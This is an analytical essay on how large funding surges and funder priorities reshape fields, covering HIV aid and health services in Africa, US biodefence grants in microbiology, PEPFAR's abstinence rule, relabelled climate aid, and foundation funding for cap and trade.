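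Other health care declined substantially where HIV spread. Where the share of adults with HIV rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of having a trained attendant at a birth fell by 14 points. Over the whole period, the same rise in HIV was associated with a fall of almost 30 points in a child's chance of being vaccinated against polio, measles or diphtheria. In Malawi, the share of women given a blood test during antenatal care fell from 54% in 1995 to 20% in 2005.

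Case and Paxson compared each region with itself over time, because regions with a lot of HIV had started with better care than the others. They had only one HIV measurement per region, from the latest survey, and estimated earlier levels by assuming a steady rise from zero in 1980. If 10% of a region's adults had HIV in 2005, for example, their estimate for 1995 would be 6%. When they dropped this assumption and compared trends in regions with high and low HIV, they still found a widening gap. They also found little sign that the cause was household poverty or that HIV-positive women were avoiding clinics. The care itself seemed to have deteriorated, either because trained staff were scarcer or because clinics had moved staff and supplies to HIV patients.

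However, the gap began to open in the mid-1990s, and HIV aid grew little until 2000. In 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving HIV treatment. Case and Paxson concluded that the aid was unlikely to explain much of the decline. They had mainly measured the damage the epidemic did before the money came. Donors sent most HIV money to the places with the most HIV, so later researchers who compare countries with more and less HIV aid may blame the aid for a deterioration that had started years earlier.

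Even the link with the epidemic is now less certain. Reed and colleagues repeated the main test on other data in 2020 and found no statistically significant effect of HIV prevalence, according to FORRT's *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

Grépin (2012) examined how HIV aid affected other health services in sub-Saharan Africa, using data from 2003 to 2010. In some countries, more HIV aid was associated with fewer childhood vaccinations, and the reductions were largest where health workers were scarcest. But HIV aid may have improved some care for pregnant women, such as blood testing.

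Both results fit the way clinics work. HIV programmes test pregnant women's blood because a mother who knows she has HIV can take drugs to protect her baby. A laboratory that handles those samples can also test for other things. Vaccination benefits less from a laboratory, and it needs nurses' time, which the HIV clinic also needs. A country with plenty of nurses can run both services, but one with very few may have to choose between them.

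Other research supports the positive half of this result. *PEPFAR programs linked to more deliveries in health facilities by African women* (2012) found that where PEPFAR was active, women without HIV were more likely to give birth in a health facility, possibly because they could use PEPFAR-funded buildings and equipment. In Nigeria, donors renovated clinics and equipped laboratories. *Impact of global health governance on country health systems* reports that donors' staff also inspected the HIV services the donors funded, so those services kept up their standards even when other parts of the same hospital were working badly.

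### Deaths from all causes

The strongest evidence that HIV money did not damage health care overall comes from total deaths. If HIV programmes had saved their own patients but caused more deaths among other people, deaths from all causes would have fallen by less than deaths from HIV, or might even have risen.

*HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid, Holmes and colleagues, 2012) compared changes in the risk of death for adults aged 15 to 59 in nine African "focus countries", where PEPFAR worked most intensively, and 18 other African countries between 1998 and 2008. It used household surveys in which people reported whether their adult siblings were alive and, if not, when they had died. Once PEPFAR was running, adults in the focus countries had a 16% lower risk of dying in a given year (95% confidence interval 1% to 28%), after adjustment for differences such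 as income, HIV prevalence and the quality of government.

The regression's 16% is the better estimate because it corrects for lasting differences between countries. Death rates adjusted only for age suggest a much larger effect. Between 2003 and 2008, they fell from 8.3 to 4.1 per 1,000 adults in the focus countries and from 8.5 to 6.9 in the others, but the set of countries in each average also changed. *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality* (Hein, Bagenda and Luo, 2020) lists survey dates showing that only three focus countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania) and three of the others had a survey late enough to cover 2008. The only survey from Mozambique, whose doctors were moving to NGOs, ended in January 2004, so the study contains almost no evidence on what PEPFAR did there.

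Hein and colleagues repeated Bendavid and colleagues' analysis and got the same result. They also examined why an earlier study by Duber and colleagues, which used national statistics from 2000 to 2006, had found no effect on mortality. When they restricted the Bendavid data to those years, the estimated reduction in the risk of death was 13% and just missed statistical significance. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because PEPFAR had barely started in 2003 and a shorter period includes fewer deaths.

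The comparison countries also received HIV aid, averaging $77 per adult with HIV in 2008, compared with $171 in the focus countries. The study therefore estimates the effect of additional HIV aid, which probably understates the effect of HIV aid as a whole. The United States also did not choose the focus countries at random, and they may have differed in ways the regression could not adjust for. But Bendavid and colleagues also compared districts within Tanzania and Rwanda, and found lower mortality where PEPFAR was more active.

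It is unclear whether PEPFAR harmed patients with other conditions. aidsmap's *PEPFAR funding linked to lower death rate from all causes in Africa* reports an estimate by Bendavid and colleagues that the programme prevented 740,800 adult deaths from all causes between 2004 and 2008. Using UNAIDS data, they estimated that it prevented 631,388 HIV deaths. The all-cause figure is larger, so there is no sign that other deaths rose, but its confidence interval runs from 443,300 to 1,808,500. If the HIV figure is right, deaths from other causes could have risen by nearly 190,000 or fallen by more than a million. Bendavid said that the evidence against unintended harm was inconclusive.

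Adult deaths also don't measure the harm that Grépin found, because a child who dies after missing a measles vaccination does not appear in a study of people aged 15 to 59. The mortality results make it very unlikely that HIV money did more harm than good to adults in the focus countries, but HIV programmes could still have taken nurses from children's clinics while saving hundreds of thousands of adults.

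Newer studies cover more countries and years and find larger effects, but their comparisons are weaker. *Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief* (Gaumer, Luan and colleagues, 2024) compares 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with 67 that received little or none, and attributes a 10–21% fall in the overall death rate between 2004 and 2018 to PEPFAR. In 2004, life expectancy was 61 in the PEPFAR countries and 71 in the comparison countries, and HIV prevalence was 3.0% and 0.2%, so the comparison countries had much less room to improve. They also had lower birth rates, so their populations were probably ageing faster. Ageing raises the number of deaths per 1,000 people even if health care is getting better, which could explain why their death rate rose slightly after 2004.

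The latest estimate uses a similar dataset and comparison group. Crown, Stenoien and colleagues (2026), in *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries*, calculate that PEPFAR prevented 84.58 million deaths in 30 countries between 2004 and 2022, more than three times the 26 million usually credited to it. If they are right, the death rate in those countries without PEPFAR would have been about 13.1 per 1,000 in 2019, higher than the 12.5 recorded in 2003. PEPFAR would also have prevented 7 million deaths in 2019 alone, although AIDS has never killed much more than about 2 million people worldwide in a year. This is hard to believe, and the choice of comparison group probably explains much of the estimated benefit.

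Crown and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gaumer and colleagues that linked PEPFAR to lower child mortality and higher vaccination rates. These outcomes are relevant to testing Grépin's result, but average vaccination rates across many countries could rise even if they fell in the countries with the fewest nurses.

### Microbiology after the anthrax attacks

American microbiologists made a similar complaint about biodefence. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), pays for much of the country's research on microbes. Its biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.16 billion in 2003.

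In March 2005 *Science* published a letter to the NIH's director that Richard Ebright of Rutgers University had organised and more than 750 microbiologists had signed. *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues) compared the grants NIAID awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those it awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned likely bioweapons, such as anthrax, rose from 33 to 497. Grants for the harmless or well-understood microbes that biologists use to study how all bacteria work fell 41%, from 490 to 289, and grants for other disease-causing microbes fell 27%, from 627 to 457. The letter described "a massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from ordinary microbiology.

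NIAID, then directed by Anthony Fauci, rejected this. In NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), officials pointed out that the second period was eight months shorter than the first. That accounts for only part of the decline. If NIAID awards grants evenly through the year, adjusting for the shorter period reduces the falls from 41% to 32% and from 27% to 16%.

A more serious objection was that the signatories had counted grants from only four NIH review panels, while between 21 and 30 panels had reviewed applications on bacterial physiology. They had also searched a database for disease names, but a grant that mentions plague is often about something else. NIAID published its own count of its main research grants.

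| NIAID research project grants | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence, number | 82 | 95 | 190 | 491 | 741 | 887 |
| Biodefence, $ million | 21 | 27 | 46 | 205 | 477 | 484 |
| Everything else, number | 3,168 | 3,242 | 3,398 | 3,478 | 3,376 | 3,280 |
| Everything else, $ million | 1,162 | 1,324 | 1,422 | 1,483 | 1,565 | 1,622 |

Funding for other research grew every year, but the number of grants for it fell by 6% between 2003 and 2005. NIAID attributed the fall to the rising cost of each grant as its total budget levelled off. The average cost rose by about 16% over those two years, which fits that explanation.

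Both sides could still be partly right. "Everything else" includes malaria, immunology and many other subjects, so basic research on bacteria could have shrunk while the total grew. NIAID replied that grants on bacterial physiology had increased, but it linked the increase to biodefence money, and the signatories were complaining about research outside biodefence. Biodefence money also paid for some work on tuberculosis and salmonella, two subjects the signatories considered neglected. When a salmonella study moved to biodefence funding, the number of other grants fell by one, although the research continued.

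Biodefence did take money from other research, although NIAID said it had not. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) describes how the government told NIAID to obtain an anthrax vaccine and Congress then removed the money for it. Fauci had to find $233 million in NIAID's existing budget over two years. In the first year, half of the money came from biodefence and half from AIDS and other research, and NIAID shortened the grants it was funding by six months.

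Nobody in the dispute counted how many scientists changed fields; the letter's figures are numbers of grants. When asked whether researchers were leaving for biodefence, NIAID did not deny it, but said that scientists always move towards new questions and that people were also being trained in biodefence at the start of their careers. According to Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency*, 77 scientists who worked at the NIH later joined the criticism, and Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers.

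The surge may also have led to poor choices among the people it attracted. Scientists worried that neither the applicants nor the reviewers had much experience with the microbes involved. Birmingham reports that NIAID turned down an application from Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania, one of two researchers in the United States known to have worked on real smallpox protein before September 2001. This is one applicant's account, and experienced scientists write weak applications too. But a new field has few people who can judge its proposals, and they often want the grants themselves.

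### When a surge trains new people

Money brings in new people faster when the job needs little training, so donors can add community health workers faster than doctors. *Leveraging the lessons learned from financing HIV programs* reports that HIV programmes in Ethiopia helped to recruit 35,000 community health workers. These workers could also help with malaria and the care of mothers and babies.

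When training takes years, it matters whether anyone pays for it at the start of a funding surge. Mozambique went from one medical school to four, and by the time of Sherr and colleagues' study they could produce more than 100 doctors a year. The original school had averaged fewer than 21 a year between 1980 and 2004. The public sector was losing 3.7% of its doctors a year, or about 21 of the 574 it had in 2008. These losses were about as large as the original school's average output, but only about a fifth of the new capacity. If donors had paid for the extra places in 2003, when HIV funding began to grow, the first of those students would have graduated before the end of the decade.

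Training more graduates restores staff numbers sooner than it restores experience. A new doctor cannot run a province's health service, and the managers who could were the ones NGOs most wanted to hire. Mozambique also tried paying more for key management posts and persuaded donors and NGOs to sign codes of conduct that limited recruitment from the ministry. Sherr and colleagues found that doctors still kept leaving. An NGO that follows such a code gives up its best candidates, who may then go to an NGO that does not.

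Research lies between these cases. A microbiologist can move from salmonella to anthrax without starting again, so a funding surge can draw researchers from neighbouring fields within months. Its grants also pay for doctoral students, who become researchers several years later. Alfred Sommer, then dean of the school of public health at Johns Hopkins University, expected that many of the people attracted by biodefence money would contribute little and drop out, but that some very good ones would stay. They could stay only if the funding lasted longer than their training.

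## How funders' priorities change a field's aims

Mission drift is a change in aims or methods to match what funders will pay for. A microbiologist may move from salmonella to anthrax simply because anthrax grants are easier to get, and organisations and whole fields can shift in the same way. This drift is hard to see in budgets because total spending on the cause may keep growing.

A field's aims can drift towards its funders' priorities in three ways. Donors can attach rules to their money. Recipients can relabel existing work in terms that donors like. A few large funders can also agree on one strategy, which leaves groups that favour another with few places to apply. HIV aid, development aid and American climate philanthropy each provide a well-documented case. Such drift is not necessarily harmful, since funders are sometimes right about what a field should do.

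### The abstinence rule in HIV prevention

The law that set up PEPFAR reserved a third of its prevention money for programmes that promoted sexual abstinence and faithfulness. The idea had some support from Uganda's early success in slowing its epidemic, which many people credited to a programme called Abstinence, Be Faithful and Condomize (KPBS, 2016). But the law reserved money for only the first two parts of that programme. Randomised trials in the United States had also found that abstinence education neither prevented teenage pregnancies nor reduced risky sex, and nobody had done similar studies in Africa.

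Requiring a minimum share of funding for one activity limits what can be spent on the others. If a third of HIV prevention money must go to promoting abstinence and faithfulness, a team with $30 million can spend at most $20 million on all other prevention, even in a country where HIV spreads mainly through shared needles.

Congress had ordered a review of PEPFAR from the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health. The resulting report, *PEPFAR Implementation* (2007), recommended that Congress remove its budget allocations for particular activities and instead hold the teams in each country accountable for results, which would let them fit their work to the local epidemic. *Institute of Medicine Report Faults PEPFAR's Prevention Politics*, by the sex education advocacy group SIECUS, quotes the review's finding that the abstinence allocation hampered prevention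 and made it harder for PEPFAR to meet its target.

The US Government Accountability Office interviewed 22 HIV specialists for *Global HIV/AIDS*. They agreed that the spending directives in the law governing PEPFAR had secured money for both prevention and treatment, but many objected to the abstinence directive. Overall, they wanted PEPFAR to rely more on data from each country.

These judgements were about flexibility and did not settle whether the abstinence programmes worked. *Abstinence Funding Was Not Associated With Reductions In HIV Risk Behavior* (Lo, Lowe and Bendavid, 2016) later tested that. PEPFAR spent more than $1.4 billion on promoting abstinence and faithfulness in sub-Saharan Africa between 2004 and 2013. The study compared 14 countries that received this money with 8 that did not, using surveys of nearly half a million people from 1998 to 2013. The funding was not associated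 with an improvement in any of the five outcomes studied: the number of sexual partners in the past year and the age at first sex, each for men and for women, and teenage pregnancy.

The US government did not pick the 14 countries at random, so behaviour there might have worsened without the programmes. Even if all the money went to those countries, each received only about $10 million a year, and a programme of that size could influence the people it reached without changing a national average. But the programmes were meant to slow national epidemics, so the national average is a reasonable test. The results are also probably biased in the programmes' favour, because people who have just been told to be faithful may report fewer partners than they had.

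The study does not estimate how many infections PEPFAR could have prevented by spending the $1.4 billion on something else, which would be the real measure of the rule's harm. The rule was also not responsible for all of that spending, because some teams would have paid for abstinence programmes anyway. Spending peaked at about $250 million in 2008, the year the requirement ended, according to Spokane Public Radio's *U.S. Spent $1.4 Billion To Stop HIV By Promoting Abstinence* (2016). By 2016 it had fallen to about $50 million a year, according to Stanford University's *Study*. This four-fifths fall suggests that the rule had led teams to spend much more on abstinence than they would have chosen to, although a new president had also taken office in 2009.

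### Development projects that became climate aid

Recipients who dislike a donor's priorities can sometimes appear to meet them by relabelling their work. The best measurements of relabelling come from foreign aid, where governments wanted to show voters that they were acting on climate change, and later had to show poorer countries that they were keeping the $100 billion promise of 2009.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps the official statistics on aid. In 1998 it introduced the "Rio markers", named after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, to record which aid projects served the summit's environmental goals. Officials in each donor country score their own country's projects. On the climate marker, a project gets 2 if cutting greenhouse gases is its main objective, 1 if it is a significant but secondary objective, and 0 if it is neither. Adaptation to a warmer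 climate did not count until 2010, when the OECD added a separate marker for it.

Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked the scores that 21 donor governments had given. They searched the descriptions of 636,962 projects from 1995 to 2008 for words related to climate change and sorted further projects by hand. The table includes adaptation as climate-related to give the donors the benefit of the doubt.

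| Donor's own score | Climate-related | Description too short to judge | Not climate-related | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as climate aid | 4,321 | 2,867 | 3,226 | 10,414 |
| Not marked | 12,238 | – | 614,310 | 626,548 |

About 31% of the marked projects clearly had nothing to do with climate change. The researchers could confirm only 27% as meeting the official definition, which was limited to cutting or absorbing emissions. Belgium had marked a "love movie festival" and a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo; someone seems to have searched for the word "climate". The United States had marked almost all its wildlife protection projects, including one on the calls of savannah elephants.

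Much of this was carelessness or confusion. Donors also failed to mark 3,254 projects that did cut emissions, more than half of all such projects in the database, and a government trying only to exaggerate would probably have marked those. But Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that political factors in the donor country systematically influenced the marking, even after they allowed for what each project actually did. *Climate Aid Reporting* (Neumann-Noel, 2022) mentions green parties' vote share among the factors they examined.

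The researchers classified projects quickly from short descriptions, so they may have made some of the mistakes themselves. They also counted projects rather than dollars. If the mislabelled projects were mostly small ones like the film festival, they made up less than 31% of the climate aid total.

Later checks have been narrower. Germanwatch, an environmental group, examined the adaptation marker and found similar problems, which it blamed on hasty scoring, unclear definitions and political motives. Neumann-Noel lists several more studies of adaptation projects, the latest from the charity CARE in 2021, and describes them as small and limited to short periods. These checks suggest that the problem outlasted the first marker, but they don't show whether it has grown or shrunk.

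Relabelling is an unusual kind of drift because the work itself may not change. The biologists went on recording elephants. But relabelling makes information about funding less reliable. A donor who sees climate aid rising may conclude that others have met the need and give less, even though the relabelled money was not new. The work may later change if an agency that has reported its roads and schools as climate projects starts choosing roads and schools that fit the description. That might be an improvement, but we cannot tell from the marker data whether it happens.

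### One strategy for American climate groups

American environmental groups chose to campaign together for a cap on carbon emissions because both their leaders and their largest funders believed in the policy.

California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007), a strategy that six foundations sponsored, made cap and trade in the United States and Europe a leading priority. Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them. The limit falls over time, and companies that can cut emissions cheaply have a reason to do so first. *Design to Win* called for philanthropists to give about $600 million a year on top of the roughly $200 million they were already giving. Three foundations then committed more than $1.1 billion to ClimateWorks, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*.

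When foundations pool their money through an intermediary, a campaign group can make one application instead of six, and funders can avoid paying for the same thing twice. A group that disagrees with one foundation can usually try another, but it loses that option if both have handed their grantmaking to the same intermediary. Critics of the Energy Foundation, which several large foundations had used in this way since the 1990s, alleged that grantees who questioned its goals were warned about their funding.

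*Climate Shift* (Nisbet, 2011) analysed 1,248 grants, worth $368 million, that nine foundations aligned with *Design to Win* made between 2008 and 2010. Twenty-five organisations received about half the money, and 14 of them led the campaign for cap and trade. Little of the $368 million went to new energy technology, adaptation, health or fairness to poorer communities.

In funding cap and trade, the foundations mostly enlarged an aim that part of the environmental movement already had. Only $39 million of the grants, or 11%, was explicitly for cap and trade, although some of the $48 million for policy and economic analysis probably also helped the campaign. Fred Krupp, the head of the Environmental Defense Fund, had argued for deals with business since 1986, and senators from both parties had supported cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005. As the foundations backed this aim, several big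 environmental groups moved climate change to the top of their agendas and reassigned staff to lobby on it.

### Why the carbon cap failed

The campaign worked mainly through the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), in which environmental groups and large companies negotiated a plan that both could support. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a procedure that lets a minority block a bill. In July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

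In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) compares this defeat with the success of President Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010. She argues that climate funders had paid for negotiations among insiders and television advertising, but had built no organisation that could put pressure on Congress from outside. Health reformers had Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups whose steering committee members each had to commit two staff and resources worth at least half a million dollars. When Republicans won a special Senate election in Massachusetts in January 2010 and health reform seemed close to collapse, the coalition's local groups pressed wavering Democrats to pass it.

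Companies negotiating the USCAP plan could also belong to trade associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept making concessions to hold the partnership together. Meanwhile, the advertisements promised green jobs in general terms, while opponents told families that the bill would cost each of them up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of people said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

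Supporters of the campaign offered other explanations. One was the recession, and Nisbet found that public concern about climate change peaked in 2006 and 2007, when unemployment was at its lowest for a decade, and fell as people lost their jobs. More often, supporters blamed Obama for putting health reform first. Skocpol answers that health reform passed in the same recession and under the same president, that its supporters made almost the same complaints about him, and that the White House had worked hard for the climate bill in the House.

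This answer is partly right, but the comparison with health reform has a flaw. Health reform could pass with Democratic votes alone, and it had cleared the Senate with exactly 60 votes before the Massachusetts election. The climate bill needed Republican senators because Democrats were divided. Forty-four had voted against it in the House, many from places that depended on coal or oil. Meanwhile, conservative activists in the Tea Party movement were punishing Republicans who compromised. Skocpol accepts that the 60-vote rule and the split among Democrats made the defeat unsurprising. Health Care for America Now kept wavering supporters behind health reform, but nobody knows whether a similar network could have converted opponents of the climate bill.

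Another reply was that the environmental groups' opponents had more money, but the evidence is disputed. Nisbet estimated that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, while conservative groups and industry associations spent $259 million. Many of these estimates rest on round guesses, such as that climate and energy took 80% of the Sierra Club's policy spending. American law also restricts lobbying by charities. By Nisbet's figures, 19% of the environmental groups' money was free of those restrictions, compared with about two-thirds of their opponents'. The opponents therefore had more money free of the restrictions, roughly $173 million against $75 million.

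Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011) reanalysed the data with the sociologist Robert Brulle, who had reviewed Nisbet's financial analysis and then withdrew his name from the study. By its count, opponents outspent environmentalists by 8 to 1 on lobbying in 2009 and by at least 4 to 1 on advertising. Nisbet's lobbying totals for the two sides were much closer, at $229 million and $272 million, but they cover every issue and include companies such as General Electric, which supported the bill and also lobbied on many other issues. The ratio depends heavily on who counts as a supporter. Skocpol thinks Nisbet overstated the environmental groups' resources, but that they still had enough money for how they spent it to matter.

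Foundations also paid for these analyses. The Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned Skocpol's report, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?*, the Nathan Cummings Foundation funded Nisbet's with a $100,000 grant and had also given millions to the Breakthrough Institute. The institute promotes public investment in new energy technology, and Nisbet concluded that funders should give more to groups working on it. This funding does not make either analysis wrong, but a field that depends on a few donors will struggle to find anyone independent to judge those donors. AI safety, which has donors who own shares in AI companies, faces the same difficulty.

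The defeat is weak evidence that the funders made a foolish bet. Both presidential candidates in 2008 supported a version of cap and trade, and even Skocpol says the plan did not look irrational at the time. A more convincing criticism is that the field had no second plan. Senators proposed alternatives in 2010, including an emissions limit for power companies alone and a carbon tax with the proceeds returned to citizens. No strong coalition supported either, because the organisations that could have built one had spent three years working on the cap.

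### What funders did next

After 2010, money for carbon pricing almost disappeared. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) classifies 2,502 American grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015.

| Purpose of grants, 2011–2015 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Communication, media and public mobilisation | $151.5m |
| Renewable energy and energy efficiency | $140.3m |
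| Opposing coal | $42.2m |
| Low-carbon cities and regional economies | $18.7m |
| Local adaptation | $17.3m |
| Fairness for low-income and minority communities | $16.2m |
| Carbon capture and storage | $1.3m |
| Promoting a carbon tax or cap and trade | $0.7m |
| Promoting nuclear power | $0 |

Carbon pricing fell from about 11% of grants in Nisbet's first study to about 0.1% in the second. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different sets of foundations and use different categories, and the second lacks three years of grants from ClimateWorks. But no plausible correction would remove a fall that large.

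Funders also responded to the complaint that they had neglected ordinary citizens, but less than the totals suggest. They gave $23.3 million for public mobilisation on climate change, of which $10 million went to the Nature Conservancy and $8 million to a joint project of the big environmental groups. Across all funding, 20 organisations received $230.4 million of the published total of $556.7 million, or 41%, although Nisbet writes that they received more than half. The money was still concentrated, but somewhat less than before.

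Two donors provided most of the money for the campaign against coal. Bloomberg's foundation gave $20 million for the Sierra Club's work, and the MacArthur Foundation gave $15 million. Much of the other change came from smaller foundations, which helped make the field more varied because they had never joined the *Design to Win* group.

Inside Philanthropy's *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?* (2020) reports that the original funders, the main supporters of cap and trade, had also put increasing sums into local organising since 2009. But a few foundations still provided much of the money. *Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy* (Kavate and Harris, 2021) found that the ten largest supplied half of all foundation funding for climate and clean energy.

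### When donors are right to direct a field

Donors can correct some of a field's mistakes. For decades some climate advocates treated adaptation as taboo because they feared that preparing for a warmer world would weaken the case for preventing warming. But people in places that were already flooding needed help whatever happened to emissions. After 2010 the Kresge Foundation provided $11.4 million for local adaptation, about two-thirds of what the 19 foundations spent on it. Kresge had been one of the funders aligned with *Design to Win*, so these grants departed from its own group's plan.

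A shared strategy can also succeed. The Energy Foundation says it helped pass renewable energy requirements in dozens of American states. Nisbet, who is generally critical of these funders, agrees that their long campaign produced many of the market forces now driving renewable energy. The carbon cap, which never came to a vote in the Senate, was only one part of the plan, and judging the strategy by it alone leaves out most of the work. By 2011 ClimateWorks and its partners had made more than 2,500 grants in the United States, China, India, Europe, Latin America and Indonesia, according to ClimateWorks (2011).

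The critics may also have exaggerated how narrow the funding was. Nisbet cites a 2007 study by Delfin and Tang, who examined grants from the Energy Foundation, Hewlett, Packard and others and found support for local activists as well as national groups. But the study predates the *Design to Win* money, so it is better evidence about the 1990s and early 2000s than about the campaign for a cap.

Rules can be defended on similar grounds. The HIV specialists whom GAO interviewed thought that Congress's directives had protected money for treatment and prevention. Without the directives, a government team under pressure might have spent it on whatever was easiest to deliver. General health services had no comparable protection. The abstinence rule was worse than the others because Congress had fixed the method in law for every country, on thin evidence.

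Mission drift can simply be learning, as when PEPFAR retreated from abstinence programmes and the foundations retreated from carbon pricing. Both had good reason to change course. But the foundations may have learned too much from one defeat. The carbon-pricing bill had failed in a deep recession, against an unusually united opposition, and neither condition had to last. The foundations cut carbon pricing to about a hundredth of its former share of their funding, when cutting it to a tenth would have kept some expertise in place for another attempt. The size of the cut seems to reflect the same habit of moving together that had produced the campaign.

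The Institute of Medicine's remedy for PEPFAR was to set targets and let the teams choose their methods. That suits a programme that can count patients and infections. Advocacy is harder to judge by numbers, because whether a campaign wins may not depend on how good it was. Several critics of *Design to Win* therefore recommended "spread betting", or supporting many organisations with different theories of how change happens. This works only if the funders disagree with one another. Many energy experts thought that deep cuts in emissions would need nuclear power, but 19 foundations with separate boards and staff made 2,502 grants in five years, none of them to promote it.

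## Why maintenance and basic capacity stay underfunded

Funders with new money often pass over disease laboratories, trained epidemiologists and databases through which hospitals report cases, even though these, unlike nuclear power, have hardly any opponents. This basic capacity supports every health programme, which is one reason no single programme's managers want to pay for it.

Suppose a national laboratory costs $1 million a year to run and would save five disease programmes $400,000 each. Together they would save $2 million, twice what the laboratory costs, but a programme that paid for it alone would lose $600,000. The five could split the bill at $200,000 each, but each does best if the other four pay. A donor who has to report on malaria can also justify buying bed nets more easily than funding a shared laboratory.

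It is also hard to win support for results that nobody can count. In *AIDS*, a lecture he gave while head of UNAIDS, Piot (2008) explained that affordable HIV drugs had helped win over politicians because politicians could count the people on treatment. Prevention was harder because "you basically need to count non-events". Disease surveillance has the same problem, which Peter Sands has described for preparedness in general.

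Another disadvantage of running costs is that they never end. A donor can finish building a laboratory, but someone must pay its technicians every year afterwards. A donor who pays their salaries has nothing new to announce in the second year and cannot withdraw without closing the laboratory.

### The argument over HIV money

Unlike basic health services, HIV programmes had patients to count, drugs to buy and activists to demand those drugs. Roger England, chairman of Health Systems Workshop, thought HIV was getting too much money as a result. His *Are we spending too much on HIV?* (England, 2007), in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), compared HIV's share of health aid with its share of the disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

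HIV's share of health aid was far larger than its share of the disease burden. But *HIV Spending as a Share of Total Health Expenditure*, a study of many countries, includes health spending from all sources, not just aid, and reaches a very different result.

| Spending | HIV's share of the money | HIV's share of the disease burden |
|---|---|---|
| Health aid to low- and middle-income countries, 2004 | 21% | 5% |
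| Health aid to sub-Saharan Africa, 2004 | 40% | 17.6% (2001) |
| All health spending in the countries studied, 2007 | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| All health spending in 28 countries of sub-Saharan Africa, 2007 | 19.4% | 17.6% (2001, whole region) |

Sub-Saharan Africa was the only region where HIV's share of all health spending exceeded its share of the disease burden, and the difference was small by England's own figure for the burden. The years and countries do not match exactly, but the table suggests that donors were mostly paying to fight a disease that African governments could not afford to treat.

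Equal shares are a poor test of good spending because some diseases are much cheaper to fight than others. England's stronger argument was that a dollar spent on vaccines, malaria or tuberculosis saved more healthy life than a dollar spent on HIV. Falling drug prices later weakened that argument. *Exceptional epidemics* (Whiteside and Smith, 2009) puts the cost of the standard HIV drugs at about $92 per patient a year, down from about $10,000 before cheap generics. But care costs more than the drugs alone. One programme in Malawi spent $237 a year on each patient, while the government spent $14 per person on all health care.

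England also argued that the HIV effort, which he called "the biggest vertical programme in history", built structures alongside the health service, competed for its staff and left it no stronger. Nurses and midwives could have tested pregnant women for HIV as part of ordinary antenatal care, but donors often set up separate services. Only 9% of pregnant women with HIV received drugs to protect the baby. England wanted the Global Fund to stop reserving money for particular diseases and pay into common budgets, which each country would spend according to its own priorities.

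In 2008 England made the argument again in the BMJ, more harshly, and called for UNAIDS to be closed. He claimed that HIV caused 3.7% of deaths but received 25% of health aid (quoted in Smith and Whiteside, 2010, *The history of AIDS exceptionalism*). He had allies, including Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, who told journalists that in public health "the loudest voice gets the most money" (CTV News).

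In a lecture a week after that second article, Piot dismissed the idea that stronger health systems would solve everything as "the health system's myth". He said that waiting for them before offering treatment would have led to at least 2 million deaths. He did not show how he reached that number, but it is plausible. About 200,000 people in poorer countries were on treatment in 2001 and 3 million by the end of 2007, and many of them would have died within a few years without the drugs. Better clinics would also do little for most HIV prevention, which has to reach drug users, sex workers and others outside the health service.

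Piot was less convincing on whether HIV had too much money. He said countries had spent $10 billion in 2007 and needed $17 billion, but a shortfall against a field's own estimate of its needs doesn't show whether another field needs the money more. He conceded that all areas of health were short of funds.

Piot and England disagreed mainly about what donors would do without a disease to fight. Piot complained that two decades of common health budgets had produced plenty of process and no results for patients. England assumed that donors would give the same money to general care if asked. Most HIV money seems to have been additional to other health aid, so at least some of it would probably never have reached general clinics otherwise. Features such as separate targets and patients whom donors could count made HIV aid distort health services, but they also raised the money.

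Whiteside and Smith took a position between the two. They wanted special funding for HIV in countries where more than 10% of adults had it or where patients relied on foreign money to stay alive. They thought countries where it was rare should treat it like any other disease. They accepted that HIV programmes were often badly planned. In West Africa, for instance, most prevention money went to the general population although sex workers were central to the epidemic.

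The debate had gone on for years with very little data when the World Health Organization Maximizing Positive Synergies Collaborative Group (2009) published *An assessment of interactions between global health initiatives and country health systems*. The group wrote that most of the evidence so far had come from "speculation and anecdotes". It combined existing research with 15 new studies of how disease programmes and health systems affected each other. It concluded that disease programmes should give health systems a higher priority and collect better information about their own effects, according to a summary by IDDO, an infectious-disease data organisation. The group also wanted donors to spend more on both disease programmes and health systems, but this did not answer England's question of what to do if donors would not.

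Its most practical recommendation was to include measures of the health system in the programmes' targets. If managers have to report how many clinics have a working laboratory, as well as how many patients take HIV drugs, laboratories are more likely to be funded. Managers may then neglect whatever the targets still leave out.

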